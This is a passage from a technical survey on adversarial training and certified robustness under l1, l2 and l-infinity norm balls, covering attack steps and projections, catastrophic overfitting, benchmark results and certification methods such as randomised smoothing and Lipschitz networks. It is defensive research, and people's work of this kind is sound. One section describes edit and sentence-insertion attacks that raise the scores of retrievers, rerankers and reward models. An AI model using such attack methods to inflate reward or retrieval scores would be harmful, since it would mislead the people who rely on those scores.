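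For a smooth loss, the error is at most ½Mr², where M is the largest curvature in the ball and r is the largest ℓ2 length of any perturbation in the ball. For the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls, r is ε, and for the ℓ∞ ball it is ε√d. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the bound is about 12 times as large for ℓ∞ at the same curvature. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. These units create kinks where the gradient jumps and the bound does not apply.

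Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give a related condition for the ℓ2 ball. They look for a change of length ε that points along the gradient at the altered input rather than the original one. They argue that repeating the gradient step converges to such a change if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖₂ is below 1, where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The condition fails when the radius ε is large, the loss is strongly curved or the gradient is close to zero.

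The expansion also works for sets that are not balls. Suppose natural images lie near a smooth surface and the set contains only changes along that surface, bounded in ℓ2 norm. Shaham and colleagues show that the worst small change follows the part of the gradient that is tangent to the surface. They use this to relate robust training to an older method, the Manifold Tangent Classifier, which penalises a network's sensitivity in the tangent directions.

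### Steps and projections

Most adversarial training of networks finds a harmful change by gradient ascent on the input, then updates the weights as if that change were the worst one. A single-step attack maximises g·δ over the ball once. A multi-step attack, usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and projecting the total change back onto the ball if it falls outside.

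| Uncertainty set | Single step of size ε | Projection of a change that is too large |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | change only the value with the largest absolute gradient, by ε | move all entries towards zero by a common amount, stopping at zero, until their absolute values sum to ε |
| ℓ2 ball | εg/‖g‖₂ | shorten the change to length ε |
| ℓ∞ ball | ε times the sign of each entry of g | limit each entry to the range from −ε to ε |

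Mehouachi and Jabari fill in the cases between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For an ℓp ball with p of at least 2, the single step changes feature j by

$$\delta_j=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_j)\left(\frac{|g_j|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Suppose one gradient entry is a hundred times smaller than another. The step in the smaller entry's coordinate is 1 per cent as large as the step in the other's at p = 2, 86 per cent as large at p = 32, and equally large in the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ∞ step also jumps from −ε to ε when a gradient entry changes from negative to positive, whereas for finite p the step passes smoothly through zero.

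The number and size of the steps are separate choices. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained with ten steps of 2/255 for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and ten steps of 15/255 for an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. Ten steps can therefore cover 2.5 times the ℓ∞ radius but only 1.2 times the ℓ2 radius. The norm hardly affected training time, with one pass through CIFAR-10 taking 309 seconds for ℓ∞ and 292 for ℓ2.

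The pure ℓ1 step is impractical because it changes only one value at a time. SLIDE, a common ℓ1 attack, changes the 1 per cent of values with the largest gradients at each step, or about 31 values in a 32×32 colour image.

### Images must stay between 0 and 1

Every value in an altered image must stay between 0 and 1, so the true uncertainty set is the part of the ball that keeps the image in this range. For example, if three values are (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) and the loss gradient is (4, 3, 1), the attacker wants to raise all three but can raise them by at most 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows the first-order rise in the loss for three ways of handling these limits.

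| Uncertainty set | Step that ignores the limits | Same step, clipped to the range | Best change that respects the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius 1 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 2.55 | 1.38 | 1.95 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Clipping does not weaken the ℓ∞ attack, because the limits and the ball both restrict each value separately. The ℓ2 attack loses some length that it could have used on other values. The ℓ1 attack puts its whole budget on the first value, and clipping removes nine tenths of it. The best ℓ1 change instead raises the first value by 0.1 and the second by 0.6, and changes the third by the remaining 0.3.

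The problem is worse at realistic sizes. At the usual ℓ1 radius of 12, every corner of the ball lies far outside the set of valid images. When an ℓ2 change of length 0.5 is spread evenly over the image, the limits on pixel values matter mainly for values that are almost black or white.

Projection has the same difficulty. Suppose an ℓ1 attack on these three values proposes the change (1, 0.5, 0.1). Projecting it onto the ball of radius 1 and then clipping leaves (0.1, 0.25, 0), which uses only 0.35 of the budget. The nearest change that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.5, 0.1), which uses 0.7. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) gives the exact projection, which it credits to earlier work. The method moves every entry towards zero by λ, clips the result to the permitted range, and uses bisection to find the smallest λ that meets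 the budget.

### How concentrated must an ℓ1 attack be?

Published ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. Shirian and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They fixed the ℓ1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet photographs, and capped the change to any single value. With a cap of 2/255, an attack that uses the full budget of 4 must change at least 510 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values.

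They ran three attacks on six ordinarily trained networks. In all 18 combinations, the change to any single value could be capped at 32/255 or less while the attack kept at least 95 per cent of its original success rate. At the tightest such cap, the median attack kept 97 per cent of its success, its largest single change fell by 80 per cent, and the effective number of altered values nearly tripled. On ImageNet, one attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 89 per cent of the images the network had classified correctly, and on 85 per cent with a cap of 4/255.

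The first-order expansion suggests why. Ignoring the image limits, a change with budget B and cap c can raise the loss by at most about B times the average of the B/c largest absolute gradient entries. For B = 4 and c = 16/255, the average covers about 64 entries. The cap therefore reduces this increase only slightly if the 64th largest entry is not much smaller than the largest, but greatly if a few entries dominate the gradient.

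However, an attacker has to account for the cap while constructing the attack. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one method had a success rate of 47 per cent and another 4 per cent when their finished attacks were clipped at 16/255. When the same methods applied the cap at every step, both succeeded on about 92 per cent of images.

Results varied more among networks trained to be robust. The strongest attack tested kept its success at a cap of 32/255 on a network trained against ℓ1 changes, but fell below the 95 per cent mark at every cap on two networks trained against ℓ∞ changes. This fits the shape of the sets, since ℓ∞ training covers small changes to many values but not large changes to a few. The result also depends on the attack, since SLIDE still met the mark at a cap of 4/255 on one of these two networks.

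These attacks can be far from exact. On an ImageNet vision transformer, an attack succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images without a cap and 78.75 per cent with a cap of 32/255. Any change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some harmful changes.

### What the ℓ2 ball no longer guarantees

A linear classifier with non-zero weights has a single worst change within an ℓ2 ball because the ball is round. Even a tiny neural network can have more than one. For example, two ReLU units can compute the score 1 − |x₁|, which is positive near the origin. At x = (0, 0) and an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, the changes (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) both lower the score to −0.5, and no other change in the ball lowers it as much. The score has no gradient at the origin. Software that assigns a slope of zero to a ReLU at its kink would compute a gradient of zero there, so a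 single-step attack would leave the input unchanged.

When an input has several worst-case perturbations, the robust loss usually also has a kink as a function of the network's parameters. If two perturbations tie and their losses respond differently to a change in the parameters, the slope of the robust loss depends on which one becomes larger. Unlike the kinks in the linear problem, these come from the network itself, so no choice of norm ball can rule them out.

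The training loss is also no longer convex in the parameters. Suppose a linear network has one feature and score uvx, with a positive example at x = 1 and a radius of 0.5. The parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a robust margin of 0.5 and a logistic loss of 0.47. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 0.69. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. All three norms are the same when there is only one feature, so the shape of the set does not cause the non-convexity.

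The inner problem may still have some structure. Mehouachi and Jabari plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 training images and found that it became roughly convex in the input within ten passes through the data. If it were exactly convex throughout the ball, some worst change would lie on the boundary, and for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, at a corner. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, an attacker could then solve the ℓ1 problem for a CIFAR-10 image by trying all 6,144 corners. The ℓ∞ ball has far too many corners to try, and the ℓ2 ball has none, so any point on its surface could be the worst.

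### The first comparison of the three sets

Shaham and colleagues trained networks against all three sets in 2015. They started with an ordinary network for MNIST digits and another for CIFAR-10 photographs, and attacked each with a single step in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. This produced 1,203 altered digits and 1,712 altered photographs, all of which fooled the original networks. Some of the digits differed from the originals in a single pixel. They then retrained each network using one norm at a time, updating only on images altered by a single step in that norm.

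| Training set | Stored altered digits | Unaltered digits | Stored altered photographs | Unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0% | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% |
| ℓ1 | 33.83% | 99.16% | 56.31% | 91.11% |
| ℓ2 | 76.55% | 99.28% | 59.92% | 91.04% |
| ℓ∞ | 79.96% | 99.33% | 65.01% | 91.36% |

The experiment is historically important because it showed that robust optimisation with any of the three balls could make a network more stable without reducing its accuracy. The paper concludes that ℓ∞ training gives the best results, but the experiment does not establish which norm is best.

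The stored images target weaknesses of the original network, and a retrained network may have others. Only a new attack on the retrained network would find these. The new attacks in the paper used single ℓ∞ steps, the same kind of change the ℓ∞ network had trained on. A single step can also miss harmful changes elsewhere in the ball. The paper does not state the training radii, so the ℓ1 network may simply have trained on weaker changes.

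The stored collection also mixes changes from all three norms in unstated proportions, which can decide the ranking. Suppose network A classifies 90 per cent of the ℓ∞ images and 30 per cent of the ℓ1 images correctly, while network B manages 60 and 70 per cent. On a collection of 80 per cent ℓ∞ images and 20 per cent ℓ1 images, A scores 78 per cent and B scores 62. If those proportions are swapped, A scores 42 per cent and B scores 68. On the digits, the gap between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks was 41 images, which a modest shift in the mixture could reverse.

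### When single-step training collapses

Single-step training is attractive because each update needs only two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the weights, whereas training with a ten-step attack needs eleven. But it can fail abruptly through *catastrophic overfitting*, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls, often to almost zero, while accuracy against single-step attacks stays high.

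The failure is possible because training checks only one altered point per image. Suppose an image has a margin of 2, the single step leads to a point where the margin is also 2, and halfway along the path the margin is −1. The training loss is low, but an attack with smaller steps stops halfway and succeeds. Training can reach this state by making the loss so curved around each image that the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) observed that, during training on MNIST, the single-step attack gradually stopped producing changes that harmed the network.

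Mehouachi and Jabari report that collapse is mainly a problem of ℓ∞ training. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with single steps in each norm and tested it with 50-step attacks. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy collapsed and the input gradient grew at the same time. Neither happened with an ℓ2 radius of 32/255.

This comparison changes size as well as shape. The ℓ∞ step is about 14 times as long as the ℓ2 step when both are measured in the ℓ2 norm. In the same paper's tests of norms between the two, at a fixed radius of 8/255, robustness was better at first but then collapsed for p of 32 or more, while lower values of p avoided the collapse but gave less robustness. Size varies here too, since the longest change in the ball has an ℓ2 length of 0.03 at p = 2 and 1.35 at p = 32. A fair test of shape would compare ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps of similar length.

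Some evidence separates the effect of a change's length from that of its direction. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) started from a random change, added a step along the gradient's signs, and stretched the result to the ℓ2 length of a full single-step attack. At a radius of 12/255, training collapsed when the step was three quarters of the radius, but not when it was a quarter or half. The final changes all had the same length, so the direction must matter. At a radius of 8/255, none of the three steps led to collapse, and the two smaller ones gave lower robust accuracy than the largest, which reached 43.8 per cent.

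The training images also affect when training collapses. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by the length of their input gradients and trained on each group separately. As the step size grew, training collapsed first on the groups with long gradients.

Mehouachi and Jabari propose that collapse occurs when the gradient is concentrated in a few entries and the perturbation is constrained to an ℓ∞ ball. They measure the concentration of a gradient g by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and d, the number of entries, if all are equally large. Dividing this number by d and taking the square root gives the cosine of the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps. For an image with 3,072 values and a gradient for which the measure is 300, the angle is 72 degrees, so most of the ℓ∞ step goes into directions in which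 the gradient predicts little effect. They choose the p of the ℓp norm during training, using lower values for more concentrated gradients. They report competitive robustness without the usual fixes, which add random noise or penalise differences between nearby gradients. This result supports the explanation but does not prove it, since lowering p also shortens the step.

### Robust accuracy on standard image benchmarks

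Researchers usually compare robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 models in July 2026. The table gives the highest robust accuracy in each category. All four leading entries come from one method, MeanSparse.

| Images | Uncertainty set | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
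|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted networks may do better. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) came close on CIFAR-10 with a different architecture in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their transformers reached 74.97 per cent under ℓ∞ and 86.06 per cent under ℓ2. Their clean accuracy was higher, at 95.76 and 97.00 per cent respectively.

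The 12-point lead of ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 reflects the radii, so it does not mean that networks resist ℓ2 changes more easily. Bunzel describes the ℓ2 set of radius 0.5 as the weaker threat. A similar lead appears when the architecture and training method stay the same. Jin and colleagues trained a small network against each set and tested it with a 20-step attack in the same norm. It scored 52.77 per cent under ℓ∞ at 8/255 and 68.83 per cent under ℓ2 at 128/255.

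Changing the radii can reverse the order. With the ℓ∞ radius reduced to 2/255 and the ℓ2 radius still at 0.5, a network that Jin and colleagues trained against several norms at once scored 73.6 per cent under ℓ∞ and 65.3 per cent under ℓ2. The proportion between the conventional radii also varies by data set. The conventional ℓ2 radius is 29 per cent of the length of the longest change allowed by the conventional ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10, and about 49 per cent for a 224×224 image on ImageNet, where the usual ℓ2 radius is 3.

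The radius also affects how networks rank within one norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks over a range of ℓ2 radii, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ radius varied. A curve of accuracy against radius is therefore more informative than a score at a single radius.

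Attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, because they may miss a harmful change. If ℓ2 attacks were weaker than ℓ∞ attacks, this would be another reason to distrust the comparison. Scionis and colleagues tested this with larger combinations of attacks. For the four CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 changes alone, their ℓ2 results were within 0.1 percentage points of AutoAttack's, so the high ℓ2 scores do not seem to come from weak attacks.

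Among CIFAR-10 models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, robust training reduced clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points for ℓ∞ and 4.0 points for ℓ2. The stronger set, ℓ∞, again had the larger drop. Robust training slightly raised clean accuracy in the 2015 experiments, but those used single steps of unstated size.

### Perturbing the embeddings of a language model

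Text cannot be changed by small amounts as an image can, because words are discrete. But a language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training can move these embeddings within a ball, even though the moved points do not correspond to any actual text.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained models on embeddings perturbed within an ℓ2 ball. The models were retrievers and rerankers, which score a passage's relevance to a search query, and reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. To find a perturbation, the researchers started from a random point in the ball and took one projected gradient step. They then trained the model to minimise the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at the perturbed embeddings.

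The trained models then faced attacks on real text. One attack made simple edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words, until a bad text outscored a good one. Another inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if the score rose.

| Model | Edits needed, ordinary training | Edits needed, ℓ2 training | Insertions that succeed, ordinary training | Insertions that succeed, ℓ2 training |
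|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 63 | 80 | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Reranker | 122 | 168 | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Reward model | 98 | 148 | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The average number of edits counts each failed attack as 512. The ℓ2 training made edit attacks harder in all three cases and slightly improved the retriever's and reranker's results on their normal tasks. It helped much less against inserted sentences, and for reward models a larger radius did not consistently help. Training directly on inserted sentences cut the success rate of these attacks to 10.2 per cent for the retriever and to 0.2 per cent or less for the other two.

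Geometry helps explain the difference. Swapping one token for another moves an embedding to a new point, which a large enough ball around the original would contain. Inserting a sentence makes the text longer, and a longer text lies outside every ball around the original embeddings, whatever the ball's norm or radius.

Tamber and colleagues used only the ℓ2 ball, so their gains do not show that it is better than an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ2 ball is a reasonable starting point because it does not depend on the choice of axes, and a single coordinate of an embedding, unlike a pixel or a word count, usually has no fixed meaning. An ℓ∞ ball, which limits each coordinate separately, would be harder to justify. Testing whether the choice affects robustness to real edits would require training the same model with each ball and matching the sizes of the perturbations.

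## Under which norm can a network's robustness be proved?

Researchers can prove robustness for some networks under each of the three norms, but which proof methods work well depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, so no special method is needed. For a neural network, researchers look for a *certificate*, a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction at a given input.

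### What a failed attack leaves open

Withstanding attacks does not prove that a network is robust, because attacks can miss harmful changes. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) report in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

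*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that the classification stays the same throughout the ball. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a network's accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be below its certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

A certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is confidently wrong at an input can be certified to stay wrong throughout the ball around that input.

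Because each ReLU unit is either on or off, an exact verifier could settle every case by splitting the ball into regions where the network is linear and checking each one. But the number of regions can double with every unit, and the problem is NP-complete. Faster, conservative methods either prove robustness or give no answer, and they can give no answer even when no harmful change exists.

### Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 ball

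Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every feature, and returns the most common class. This avoids analysing the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input to change the returned class.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network classifies a noisy copy of x as class A with probability p above one half. An attacker then adds δ to x. The proof assumes nothing else about the network, so it has to cover the worst network with that value of p. That network assigns the other class to the points whose likelihood increases by the largest factor when δ shifts the noisy inputs. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst network is a linear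 classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

Only the noise along δ matters for this classifier, and its standard deviation is σ. The boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. After the attack, the probability of class A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as

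$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The radius is the same in every direction because the noise is isotropic. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the most likely class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the second most likely class's probability.

At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified ℓ2 radius is about 1.16. For a 32×32 colour image, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside this ℓ2 ball has a radius √3072 times smaller, only about 5.4/255. The noise typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, far larger than the changes it protects against.

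Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger ℓ2 radius can be certified from p alone. If the network is a linear classifier, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

For a real network p has no formula, so the certifier has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of error. If the network assigns 99 per cent of the 100,000 copies to the chosen class, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.15. The same percentage of only 1,000 copies gives a radius of about 0.99. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

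Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images because it has to recognise them. On ImageNet, their best certified accuracies were 49 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 12 per cent at 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds. Later versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a further 2.7 points at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8 points at 1.

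### Uniform noise for ℓ1

For ℓ1 changes, noise drawn uniformly from a hypercube works better, with each feature shifted by between −λ and λ. Changing the input by δ moves the hypercube, and only the part that no longer overlaps the original can change the vote. That part is at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the volume, so with two classes the certified ℓ1 radius is 2λ(p − ½).

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, explain why uniform noise over a cube suits ℓ1 perturbations. The corners of the ℓ1 ball lie on the axes, so shifting the noise along an axis should reduce its overlap with the original as little as possible. In three dimensions, shifting a cube of volume 1 by a small distance t along an axis reduces the overlap by t, while shifting a round ball of volume 1 reduces it by about 1.21t.

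Their optimality theorem concerns inputs where the winning probability p is barely above one half, and Gaussian noise can certify a larger ℓ1 radius when p is higher. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and p = 0.7, the formulas give a radius of 0.35 for uniform noise and 0.26 for Gaussian noise. At p = 0.99, they give 0.85 for uniform noise and 1.16 for Gaussian. In experiments with a range of noise levels, uniform noise still did much better overall. At an ℓ1 radius of 2 on CIFAR-10, it certified 43 per cent of images, compared with 16 per cent for the earlier method based on Laplace noise.

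*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removed the sampling error. For each feature, the method draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 2λ. If the threshold falls between 0 and 1, it splits the feature's range in two, and the method replaces the feature's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. When λ is below one half, each feature has several thresholds. A change of δⱼ to feature j alters the result only if a threshold falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δⱼ|/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all features gives ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) again.

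The sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on each other, so one random number can set all of them, each with its own fixed offset. Image values come in 255 steps, so this number has only about 2λ × 255 possible values, and a computer can try them all. At the highest noise level tested, trying them all took about 3,100 evaluations and 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 random samples.

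### Why smoothing weakens for ℓ∞

Suppose one linear classifier uses a single feature, another gives equal weight to all 3,072, and x lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1.16 from both boundaries. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, both choose the winning class with probability 0.99. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is still 1.16 for the first classifier, more than the whole range of a pixel, but only 5.4/255 for the second. Because the vote is the same for both, a proof that uses only the vote can certify at most 5.4/255 for either.

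Other kinds of noise do not remove this difficulty. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider independent noise with the same distribution in every feature, symmetric about zero, with continuous support and variance σ². If p₁ ≥ ½ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading classes, the largest ℓ∞ radius that these probabilities can certify is at most

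$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

The proof uses a network whose output depends only on the sum of the features. Changing every feature by ε shifts the sum by dε, while the noise gives it a standard deviation of only σ√d. At σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the limit is about 16/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.3/255 for a 224×224 photograph. Uniform noise from a hypercube, which has the same shape as the ℓ∞ ball, is a particularly bad choice. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ℓ∞ radius it can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d, which leaves less than 0.15/255 for CIFAR-10 at the same σ.

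Yang and colleagues prove more generally that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is at most of order 1/√d for any noise distribution, even one that varies with the input. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the limit does not shrink with dimension. The theorem assumes two classes, a proof that uses only the winning probability, and a winning probability not too far above one half. It also assumes that any two inputs at a distance of at least 1 remain distinguishable after the noise. In the ℓ∞ norm, two images can be this far apart even if they differ in only one value, and few image classifiers need to distinguish such images.

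These limits apply to proofs based on a vote. A method that collects more information about the network can avoid them, and Yang and colleagues mention one that was about 100 times slower. The amount of noise can also grow with resolution. Enlarging a 56×56 image to 224×224 gives each original pixel 16 copies, and averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter. A network could then tolerate four times the σ, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d.

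*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) lists the best CIFAR-10 results from converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞. Certified accuracy was 62.6 per cent at a radius of 2/255, which was competitive with other methods, but only 25.2 per cent at 8/255.

### Networks that cannot amplify a change

A network is *L-Lipschitz* if its outputs never move more than L times as far as its input. For the ℓ2 norm, a change of length ε moves the list of class scores by at most Lε, so the lead of one class over another falls by at most √2Lε. Hence the prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

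$$\frac{\text{lead of the winning class}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.42. Computing it requires only the scores from one ordinary evaluation of the network. A large lead does not guarantee a large certified radius unless L is small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead on a CIFAR-10 image fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

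Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so L is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Orthogonal layers, which only rotate or reflect their input, avoid this problem because they preserve every ℓ2 length.

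Many linear layers preserve ℓ2 length, including all rotations, because the ℓ2 ball is round. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). The ℓ2 length stays 1, but the ℓ1 length grows to 1.41 and the ℓ∞ length shrinks to 0.71. Square linear layers that preserve all ℓ1 or all ℓ∞ lengths can only reorder features and flip their signs, so a network built from them could hardly learn to mix features.

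*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines orthogonal layers with shifts of the image and an activation that takes the absolute value of some features, and scales this design to two billion parameters. A pass through ImageNet took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on one machine with eight H100 processors. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, reports that the orthogonality constraint causes a slowdown of only about 10 per cent on large benchmarks. Standard attention layers, however, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

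The proof also depends on how a program enforces and computes L. Khan and colleagues penalise violations at randomly sampled points during training, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a network that a flawed certifier classed as robust on 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

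### Boxes and distances for ℓ∞

The ℓ∞ ball is a box, so a verifier can start with an exact interval for each feature. *Interval bound propagation* carries these intervals through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have centres c and half-widths r, its outputs before the activation have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint by zero. For a single linear unit, the half-width is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same dual norm as before.

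The intervals become less precise in later layers because they ignore how units vary together. Suppose two hidden units compute ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 1), and the score is the first minus the second. For any x between −0.6 and 0.6, the score is 1. But the intervals for the units are [1.4, 2.6] and [0.4, 1.6], so the interval for the score is [−0.2, 2.2], which does not prove that the score stays positive.

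*Linear relaxation* tracks such relationships by bounding each unit above and below with linear functions. In the example, both units are always on, so the method subtracts x + 1 from x + 2 and finds the exact score. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, the upper bound on the ReLU is the line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3), which is 0.75 too high at zero. These errors accumulate with depth. The final lower bound is a linear function of the input, so its minimum over any norm ball follows from the dual norm, and the method also works for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

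Bounds this loose prove little about an ordinary network, so researchers train networks so that the bounds become tight. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses CROWN-IBP, which combines both kinds of bound. The radius grows from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through CIFAR-10, and the training loss uses the correct class's verified leads over the other classes. An image is certified only if the lower bound on every lead is positive.

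Exact verification can then settle some of the remaining cases, but it takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 GPUs in each machine for this step. The networks are also small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses seven-layer networks, which it describes as in line with recent work. Its radii are 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

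Lipschitz networks for ℓ∞ need a different kind of layer. One option is a unit that outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector w:

$$\max_j |x_j-w_j|+b .$$

If each input value changes by at most ε, each of these differences also changes by at most ε, and so does their maximum. A network made of such units is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and half the gap between its top two class scores is a certified radius. Such networks are harder to train because each unit's gradient usually depends only on the feature with the largest difference. Even so, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

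### Certified accuracy and its cost

| Set and data | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Network evaluations per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius 1, CIFAR-10 | Levine and Feizi, 2021 | 77.85% | 63.07% | about 1,100 |
| ℓ1, radius 4, CIFAR-10 | Levine and Feizi, 2021 | 54.96% | 36.46% | about 3,100 |
| ℓ2, 36/255, CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 1 |
| ℓ2, 108/255, CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1 |
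| ℓ2, radius 1, ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| ℓ2, radius 1, ImageNet | Gaussian smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% | about 100,000 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255, CIFAR-10 | converted smoothing, by 2022 | 78.8% | 62.6% | many noisy copies |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, CIFAR-10 | converted smoothing, by 2022 | 52.3% | 25.2% | many noisy copies |

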